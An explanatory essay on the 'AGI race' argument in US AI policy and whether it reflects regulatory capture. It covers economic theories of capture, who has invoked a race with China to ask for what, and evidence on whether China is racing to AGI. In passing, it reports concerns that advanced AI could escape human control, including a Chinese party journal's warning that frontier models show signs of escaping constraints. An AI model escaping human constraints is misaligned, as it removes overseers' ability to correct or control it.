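# The "AGI race" argument in AI policy and the concern about regulatory capture

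## What do an "AGI race" and "regulatory capture" mean?

An "AGI race" is a contest between countries, or between companies, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most or all of the mental work people can do. "Regulatory capture" means steering regulation towards a special interest and away from the public interest. Governments often hear that they must reach AGI before a rival does, and that rules or a slowdown would give the rival the lead. The two terms come up together because many who make this argument would profit from the policy they recommend. Some of the people who ask for stricter rules would also profit from those rules.

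### The basic terms

People mean different things by AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define it as an artificial agent that can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods and at least matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, from mathematics to literature. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written more loosely of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The difference matters for policy because a country could reach AGI in a weak sense and still lack the power that would make a race worth winning. Writers call that power a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals permanently. Some expect it only from *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work.

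A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Many proposals for AI safety rules target these models or the firms that build them. Ball (2025) gives practical reasons for this focus in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Dangerous new abilities are most likely to appear first in frontier models, and few enough firms build them that a government can track those firms without a large new staff. But many of the proposals define the frontier by a threshold. As the frontier advances, a threshold that covers only the largest companies today will later cover smaller ones, which may be unable to comply. *Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, raise a separate difficulty because their developers often cannot monitor how people use them.

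*Export controls* are government limits on selling goods or technology abroad. In AI policy, they apply mainly to advanced chips. *Preemption* is federal law or action that overrides or blocks state laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes an attempt at preemption in May 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the moratorium, the United States would lose the AI race to China. The moratorium did not become law.

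### The race argument, premise by premise

In its shortest form the argument runs:

1. A rival is racing to AGI, or soon will be.
2. Whoever arrives first gains a large advantage, perhaps a permanent one.
3. Regulation slows one's own side down.
4. Therefore one's own side should regulate less.

The speaker's own side is usually the United States and the rival is usually China, though nothing in the logic depends on that.

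Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, reconstruct the case for it in more detail. Supporters assume that AGI is feasible soon and that it would bring domination, because AGI would automate most labour, large groups of AGI systems would then speed up economic and technological progress, and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Some expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI research and each advance leads to the next, so that even a short lead could grow very large. Supporters also assume that national security depends on who reaches AGI first, usually because they fear that an authoritarian state would spread its methods of control across the world.

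Many supporters accept that a badly designed AGI might escape human control. One of their replies is that researchers learn to make AI systems behave as intended mostly by studying more capable systems, so slowing AI development would also slow safety work.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a small table of payoffs to illustrate the view that countries have an incentive to race. If both countries hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever its rival does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It depends only on the order of the payoffs, which is open to dispute. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan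 Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and finds that it rests on three assumptions: that a lead gained by speed will last, that rules slow innovation, and that deregulating increases security overall. The short form of the argument above also leaves out the third assumption, which it needs to reach "regulate less". Someone could accept that a rival is racing, that the winner gains a great deal and that rules cause delays, and still think the rules are worth the delay.

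The claims about the rival and the prize also support policies unrelated to lighter rules. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country that wants to win needs to avoid slowing itself and try to slow its competitors. Export controls serve the second aim. Each policy that people use the race to defend needs a further premise of its own.

| Policy | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Fewer rules at home | Rules slow domestic developers, and the speed is worth more than the safety given up |
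| Export controls on chips | Losing access to the chips slows the rival, at an acceptable cost to one's own industry |
| Subsidies | Private investors would build too little, or too late |
| Military contracts | Much of the advantage lies in military use, so the armed forces must adopt AI early |
| State secrecy | The rival would otherwise copy or steal the lead |

One proposal can combine several of these. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original, which built the first atomic bombs, was publicly funded, run by the army and secret. People also use the race to justify private building. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that large technology companies back and President Trump has endorsed, as an investment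 that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive.

These policies enrich different people. A chip maker gains when a government subsidises data centres but loses sales when it restricts chip exports. People who believe in a race may therefore ask for different policies, and their choices could reflect self-interest.

### Why an industry might want to be regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. This is nearly the reverse of the common-sense view that companies dislike regulation and governments impose it to protect the public.

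Stigler starts from the state's power to coerce, which an industry can use in four main ways. It can seek cash subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or have the state fix prices. Cash looks the most attractive, but an industry that cannot limit the number of claimants will have to share it with every new firm the subsidy attracts. Stigler's example is the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. The quota's advantage for existing refiners was that they did not have to share it with newcomers.

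Voters put up with arrangements such as quotas because each one costs a household too little to be worth the time to study and fight it, while the few firms that gain a great deal have every reason to organise. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries can expect all ten to back a more obliging successor. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why small groups find it easier than large ones to act together.

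The evidence in the article was mixed. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with the railways. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser weight limits on four-wheel trucks where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railway hauls were long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railways. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits. A similar test on occupational licensing gave weaker results, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant.

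Later writers have kept Stigler's mechanism but state it with less certainty. An anniversary essay in ProMarket gives his most famous line, about industries acquiring their regulation, as its prime example of overclaiming. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". The economist Sam Peltzman, whose views Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises, adds that rules that do some good on balance can still favour large firms, which is directly relevant to AI. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but their cost led many smaller banks to close or sell up.

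Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, found that some companies were afraid the reviewers would get rid of costly rules. He had expected companies to hate regulation. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws out of moral conviction, which gave the laws a public justification. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they profited when their legal competitors closed for the day.

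Baptists could be right or wrong about Sunday closing whether or not bootleggers profit from it. The same pattern can occur on more than one side of the AI debate. A safety campaigner and a large developer could both want licensing, while an official who sincerely fears China and a company that would save money from the change could both want a rule repealed.

### What it takes to show capture

By the 2000s economists had many models of how influence might work. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews them, with an emphasis on utilities. The models cover the "revolving door" between agencies and the firms they oversee, lobbying by supplying information, and coercive pressure on officials. Dal Bó judged empirical evidence "scarce". Several years later, Moss and Carpenter quoted that remark in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* and still considered it broadly correct.

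The same two scholars set out the strictest test. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as a process that consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Other interests, such as trade unions or activists, can in principle do the same. Anyone who alleges capture should do three things:

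- state what the public interest is in the case, in a form that others could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the special interest
- show that the interest acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move

Showing that an industry had a motive to influence a rule does not prove regulatory capture. Nor does showing that the industry benefited, because almost any rule benefits somebody. A cautionary example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to eventually adopt the railways' view. The letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

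Capture can also be weak or strong. Moss and Carpenter define the distinction using a regulation's benefits (*B*), its costs (*K*) and the loss that capture causes (*C*). If we take zero as the point at which a rule is worth having, capture is weak when *B − K − C* is above zero and strong when it is below. For example, if a rule has benefits of 10 and costs of 4, a capture loss of 3 still leaves the public with a net gain of 3, so the sensible response is to repair the rule. A capture loss of 8 would justify abolishing or replacing it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

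### Entry barriers and corrosion

Stigler described *entry-barrier capture*, which produces rules that keep competitors out. As an example from aviation, he pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carpenter and Moss say the board may be the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, but that even here proof of the industry's intent and action is still hard to find.

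*Corrosive capture* weakens, delays or prevents rules. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the federally chartered institutions they supervised. Carpenter and Moss present this as a plausible case of corrosive capture. The rulings preempted state law, as the proposed moratorium on state AI laws would. But they suggest that deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can judge legislators. Moss and Carpenter think that industry pressure to shrink regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it.

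Companies may also change how officials think, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls *cultural capture*. An official who has absorbed an industry's outlook may serve the industry while sincerely trying to serve the public. The race argument could work this way. Under the standard Carpenter and Moss apply to all claims of capture, a change in the intellectual climate counts only if it harms the public and firms deliberately worked to bring it about for their own benefit.

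### Two accusations

Both sides of the AI debate use this theory against each other. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology invite capture by "Big Tech", because the benefits go to a few while the costs are spread widely. It expects that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. On this view, safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading AI companies are the bootleggers. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking capture in this way.

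Critics of the race argument say that capture has already happened, but toward weaker regulation. Abiri argues that the case for deregulation persists because it serves companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* links talk of an AGI arms race to capture by private actors who shape policy to entrench their control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the criticism that many prominent promoters of the race story stand to benefit directly from it through investments and looser regulation.

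Both accusations rest mainly on who would benefit, but Carpenter and Moss ask for more than that. The harder part of their test is the public interest, which here depends on whether the race argument is correct. If a rival is close behind and arriving second would be a disaster, repealing a safety rule may serve the public even though it enriches the companies that lobbied for the repeal. If the rival is not racing, or the rule barely slows developers down, the same lobbying and repeal look like corrosive capture. A costly licence for frontier developers raises the same difficulty. It may be justified if it helps prevent a catastrophe, but if that danger is small, it may mainly protect incumbents from competition.

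## Who has used the race argument, and to ask for what?

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Americans began to cite it as a warning almost at once. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu in Transformer, traces the fear of losing an AI race to that year. It quotes a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* in which Booz Allen, a defence consultancy, and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". Over the next nine years people used the argument to ask for things as different as not breaking up Facebook and spending a trillion dollars on computing and power.

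### Early uses, 2017 to 2021

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, reportedly made one of the first pitches to mention AGI. According to a *New Yorker* investigation summarised in Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction*, Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials from 2017 onwards that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. When officials pressed him for a source, he replied, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme.

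*The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself* recounts that a senior OpenAI executive reportedly proposed a bidding war for advanced AI among the United States, China and Russia, an idea the company later dropped. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of the *New Yorker* reviewed records of the proposal. It is hard to reconcile with a patriotic pitch, but it doesn't settle what Altman believed in 2017. China had just published a real national plan, and someone who had heard an exaggerated account of it could have repeated that account in good faith.

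Facebook used the argument without mentioning AGI. Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He called Chinese technology companies "a real strategic and competitive threat" and said that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". He wanted lighter privacy rules. A press photographer also captured his notes for the hearing, which included the reply that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case senators raised the idea of breaking up Facebook. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes the notes in its 2023 history of the argument. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, made a similar point in public a year after the hearing.

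Opponents of antitrust legislation soon made the argument on national security grounds too. In September 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper in which it warned that four competition bills posed dangers to national security. Twelve former senior security officials followed with a letter in much the same words. *Politico* then found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies. The White House had already rejected the reasoning that July, in an executive order that prescribed more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies.

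In 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned of China's ambitions and called on technology companies to work with the military. Palantir and Scale AI, which both sell to the Pentagon, pressed for a bigger military AI budget. Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a $249 million contract in 2022.

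The most influential document of these years came from the National Security Commission on AI, set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The commission wrote in its 2021 report that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. Technology insiders filled many of the commission's seats, and their industry stood to gain from most of the list. But the export controls would cost American equipment makers sales, so industry interest does not fully explain the list. When the commission closed, Schmidt carried on its work through a privately funded body, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

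### AGI becomes the finish line

Until then, "winning" had mostly meant leading in a broad technology. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how this changed. In 2021 and 2022, people in Washington who worried about advanced AI were concerned with misuse in general. Their concern then narrowed to China, which might misuse AI and might also reach AGI first, gaining an unspecified strategic advantage. The policy that followed was to help American companies pursue AGI and to slow China down. The Biden administration began trying to slow China in October 2022 with sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

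Some of the people behind those controls had come to the subject because they worried about catastrophe. Jason Matheny, for instance, had researched existential risk at Oxford before working at the security commission and the White House. Liu writes that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas spread among officials: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would dominate permanently. By January 2025, Axios reporters were writing that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to China.

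The two best-known versions of the race argument about AGI are essays from 2024. In one of them, "Situational Awareness", the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Aschenbrenner called for a trillion dollars to be spent on building computing and energy infrastructure, and soon afterwards started a fund that invests in those industries.

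In "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei set out an "entente" strategy, which he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. A coalition of allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from its rivals. Once ahead, it would offer authoritarian governments a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a military that AI had made superior. Amodei has asked for tighter export controls, warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first.

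The plan's threat is credible only if the coalition's lead is large and lasting. The plan also depends on rivals waiting while that lead grows, but a government that expects to choose between changing its political system and facing a stronger army has an obvious reason to speed up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this danger about race talk in general, warning that China may feel compelled to start racing even if it is not doing so now.

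The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen also cited the rivalry with China, but he wanted fewer AI safety rules, whereas Amodei wanted fewer chips to reach China. In an essay against AI safety regulation, Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Fortune (2024) reported that he later worried, in March 2024, about an AGI arms race with China and weak security at American labs.

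### OpenAI's requests to the Trump White House

On the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Wang bought a full page of *The Washington Post* to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". A code on the page led to a letter with a five-point plan for winning. The day before, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed about as well as some leading American ones. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind an order that "hamstrung" American companies. R1 can hardly have been the reason for the decision, since both came on the same day, but it was useful for defending the decision afterwards. In Paris a few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance warned of "hostile foreign adversaries" who would turn AI into a weapon and, as Abiri recounts, cautioned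 European allies against partnering with such regimes.

The White House then asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI (2025) replied on 13 March with a submission that opened by quoting Trump's policy of enhancing America's "global dominance". Liu finds that the submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes the country in every proposal. OpenAI's general premise was that DeepSeek had shown America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing" (quoted in GZERO Media, 2025). OpenAI linked its individual requests to that premise in different ways, and Verdict and Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* give some of the details.

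| What OpenAI asked for | The link to China | What OpenAI stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from state AI laws | Fragmented state rules would slow American firms and give China an edge | Lower compliance costs |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | China's political system makes it easier to gather data | Fewer licence fees and lawsuits |
| Faster building of data centres, with the energy to run them | The same system makes it easier to expand energy supply | Cheaper and more plentiful computing |
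| Further export controls against Chinese competitors | The American lead is narrow | Weaker foreign rivals |
| More use of AI by the government | American AI must prevail over "CCP-built" AI | A very large customer |

The five requests in the table depend on competition with China to different degrees. A single national rulebook might be better than dozens of state ones even if China did not exist, so the race mainly adds urgency to that request. The copyright request depends on the race much more. Authors and publishers would give up a possible claim to payment, and the national security case for that holds only if access to their work makes a real difference to who leads. None of the five requests is absurd, and companies were not alone in making them. Just Security found that submissions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and those from think tanks and other groups converged on energy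 and infrastructure, federal preemption and export controls.

In October 2025, OpenAI made another submission, in which it sought help with funding for workforce training and again recommended that federal agencies adopt frontier AI. This time it listed its own contribution, more than $400 billion of planned investment over three years through Stargate.

By then the government had changed what it meant by winning. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance", but several officials did not expect AGI soon. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. This version of the race has no end point, and it can support selling chips abroad as readily as the AGI version supports withholding them. At an event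 that September, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country", according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology. Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulation.

In 2026 the argument entered debates about diplomacy. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI rules, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". The week Liu's history came out, however, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the US and Chinese governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading the American side.

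### The case from people with nothing to sell

Many people who make the race argument own no shares in companies it would help. Williams (2025) wrote one of the fullest statements of the argument, *Winning the Defining Contest*, as a fellow at a security research centre of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory.

Williams starts with what China's leaders say and fund. Xi Jinping has urged scientists to work with new urgency on the "front line and main battlefield of international competition", and has organized economic policy around AI and other emerging technologies. Local officials follow his lead because it helps their careers. The city of Hefei alone manages twelve government-backed venture funds, and even Moutai, a state-owned liquor company, has created funds for semiconductors and biotechnology. In March 2025 China announced a $138 billion public-private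 fund for technology. Its army hopes to leapfrog American forces by using AI in command systems, intelligence and drone swarms.

This case does not depend on AGI. Williams calls predictions of AGI speculative and expects AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. The country that puts it to use faster would gain in manufacturing, medicine and military readiness, and those gains would reinforce one another. Waiting for proof of defeat is then a poor strategy, because by that time the other side has already built its advantage into its factories and weapons. In 2018, the political scientist Michael Horowitz compared the danger to the fate of the Royal Navy, which took its superiority for granted and fell behind on aircraft carriers.

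*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, also collects reasons from the academic literature to treat AI as a security matter from the start. Most AI has both civilian and military uses. Software crosses borders far more easily than missiles do, and nobody yet knows all the ways people will use AI.

Williams asks for rapid adoption of AI in government, export controls, continued openness to foreign talent, and limits on American investment in Chinese AI, which exceeded $40 billion between 2015 and 2021. The article gives some direct evidence for the chip controls. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. Williams also warns against "undue regulation that exaggerates AI's risks" but names no rule that has slowed an American developer, and elsewhere wants "nurturing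 regulation". Williams makes a serious case that the rivalry matters and a reasonable one for controls, but mostly assumes the case for lighter rules.

Writers with no commercial stake in the race argument can still benefit from it. A bigger threat helps justify a bigger defence budget, and specialists on the rivalry are more in demand when it is urgent. But dismissing them for this would be a mistake, because the same reasoning would disqualify almost everyone who knows the subject. Even critics of the policy often share the worry behind it. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls Washington's concerns genuine and the competition real before disputing the strategy built on them. In a Brookings discussion, R. David Edelman said that some people on both sides absolutely see a race, but he doubted that this belief drives most American policy.

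### What researchers have found in the rhetoric

Liu's history draws on a longer 2026 paper that Liu wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. The four trace how the technology industry has used the China race to advance policies ranging from export controls to military partnerships to lighter regulation. Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh has gone further and concluded that "US-associated actors" almost entirely constructed and promoted the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence, as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. A history of this kind is useful for establishing when people used the argument, for example that Facebook was using it against regulation years before ChatGPT, but less useful for judging how much of that use was self-interested, because prominent examples don't show how often people with nothing to gain said the same thing.

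Transformer, which Hashim edits, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre where several architects of the chip controls had worked. It once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. Liu's article criticises that network by name, which should count in the article's favour. The article's other main target is the campaign against AI safety rules, which a funder concerned with catastrophic risk would be happy to see criticised.

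In 2023 the AI Now Institute traced the argument's use in debates over competition law, privacy law and public funding for AI. It disputed lobbyists' claim that Chinese companies were free of the constraints Americans faced, noting that Beijing was then toughening antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent and writing new data protection laws. In a 2025 sequel, the institute found that the requests had grown from deregulation to subsidies, direct investment and export controls. It acknowledged that export controls had left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy".

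In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements into themes and found three that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American AI carries American values. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism". Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, asked senators to weigh security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies.

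Leach shows that both lawmakers and witnesses used this language, but not how common it was, because he gives representative quotations and no counts. The theme is also broader than the race argument, since it includes IBM's plea for "precision regulation" and Altman's concern for small companies, and neither quotation mentions China. The industry's share of the witnesses is unclear because Leach reports in one place that 21 people testified and in another that ten of sixteen participants represented industry.

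He and Heeks reviewed 62 publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", along with policy documents from governments and think tanks. Some of the literature accepts the phrase, for the reasons already described. Critics say that it exaggerates China's abilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and may become self-fulfilling by pushing both countries to militarise. According to some of this work, China's central government itself presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local officials, companies and the public, which complicates the view that the idea is an American commercial invention. The search would have missed much of the debate, though, since many people who believe in a race never call it a cold war.

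He and Heeks also note that some critics think the rhetoric rests partly on genuine belief. Public statements can't settle whether it does, but they show who said what, when, and with which request, and whether a speaker's story changes with the audience. Zuckerberg had been courting the Chinese government two years before he warned the Senate about Chinese competitors, and observers have accused Schmidt of sounding the alarm in Washington while pursuing investments in Chinese AI. Even these cases may be innocent, because people do change their minds about China. Statements alone also can't reveal a speaker's motives when people with and without a stake in the outcome agree. Wang, who had military contracts to win, told Congress that victory would go to the country that integrates new technology into warfare fastest. Williams, who had no such contracts to win, made a similar claim, writing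 that the nation which spreads AI successfully will gain a decisive edge.

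## Is China racing the United States to AGI?

The race argument starts from the premise that the US and Chinese governments are competing to build AGI. Much of the evidence people cite for it comes from three other contests, between the two economies to put AI to use, between the two militaries for an advantage in war, and between companies. Any of these four contests is a race only if at least two sides want the same thing and speed up because of each other. China could be rich, skilled and hostile without racing to AGI, and it could also start racing later.

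### What the Chinese government has planned

A government racing to AGI would probably set AGI as a goal, concentrate computing power in a few projects, fund them heavily and keep the results secret. The United States did the equivalent to build the atomic bomb.

China's most comprehensive AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Liu's history in Transformer. Like the Internet+ initiative of 2015, it aims to spread applications across industries, and its most urgent purpose is to lift the economy and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, goes a little further and says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", cautious wording that commits the government to no particular method. The Chinese term for AGI is also less loaded than the English one, as it translates more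 directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Liu found no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI in the American style would need.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, likewise told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). The committee had called its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", so it was unlikely to welcome this view.

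Chan describes one "Manhattan Project-like program" in China, but it is for making semiconductors. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls. The state supports makers of chip tools, Huawei coordinates a network of factories and suppliers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that China cannot buy abroad. So we know roughly what a Chinese national mobilisation looks like, and nobody has found one for AGI. But chips are the input to AGI that China most lacks, so a government that wanted AGI eventually might well start with them.

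Official language changed somewhat in the autumn of 2026. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance that warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Earlier in the year Sheehan had told Liu that the party thought about AI "in a very instrumental way", and China's main economic planning agency had compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The *Qiushi* essay suggests that at least some people near the top now take superintelligence seriously, which could make them more careful or more eager to build it first.

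The planning agency also announced in November that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. This is some evidence against an all-out race, because a government that cared only about speed would have little reason to add rules. But it would not be strong evidence even if the laws were already in force, since a state can supervise its companies closely and still push them to develop AI quickly.

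A few signs suggest that China is racing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites an announced investment of 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) in AI and robotics, and reports that Chinese authorities warned AI leaders not to visit the United States. The authorities apparently feared that Americans would press the leaders for secrets or hold them as bargaining chips. But a government might do both in any important industry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that the two countries have not yet reached the level of secrecy and technology control seen in the nuclear arms race.

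The American government would not clearly pass the same test. It has declared a race, but some of its advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that the government has also repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that the first country to build AGI would dominate the world forever would probably not let its rival buy the means to build it.

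### What the companies want

A race between companies is much easier to show. Altman has written that OpenAI is "now confident we know how to build AGI" and is turning towards superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes a pitch document in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". These companies have the same goal, believe that being early matters and spend enormous sums to reach it first.

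Chinese companies have also announced AGI as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective, and Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has described it as his company's destination. The leaders of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, talk about AGI too.

An announcement takes little effort, however, and can help a company recruit researchers and attract investors. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing when Liu compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Chinese researchers also disagree more about what they are trying to build. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, doubts that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, think a true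 AGI would have to act in the physical world.

Chinese companies are therefore competing with other companies to build AGI, mostly with less money. Whether this means China is racing depends on what its government would do if one of them came close to AGI. It could take over a successful project or direct others to copy it, even if it had never planned for AGI. A state race seems to me more likely to begin this way than with a five-year plan.

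### Money and chips

A country trying to win a race to AGI would also have to invest heavily in it. Chan reports that Alibaba, one of the largest AI companies in China, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. In April 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion that year, and they have since increased their plans.

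Chips are distributed just as unevenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. China's share probably understates what Chinese companies can use, because they also rent computing power abroad. Chinese chip makers supplied nearly 41% of their home market in 2025, but their best chips are well behind Nvidia's. Huawei makes up for this by connecting large numbers of chips, which uses more electricity. China can supply that electricity more easily than most countries, having added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025.

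Chan concludes that the United States would have "the decisive advantage" if only computing power and AGI mattered. China's labs focus instead on efficiency. They design models that use only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and they store numbers less precisely to save memory.

Low spending may show that Chinese leaders don't want AGI very much, or only that they lack the resources to bet on it yet. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that a bet on sheer computing power would make little sense for Chinese labs, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, the current strategy is partly a response to scarcity and could change when chips become plentiful. Today's spending may therefore be a poor guide to Chinese policy in 2030.

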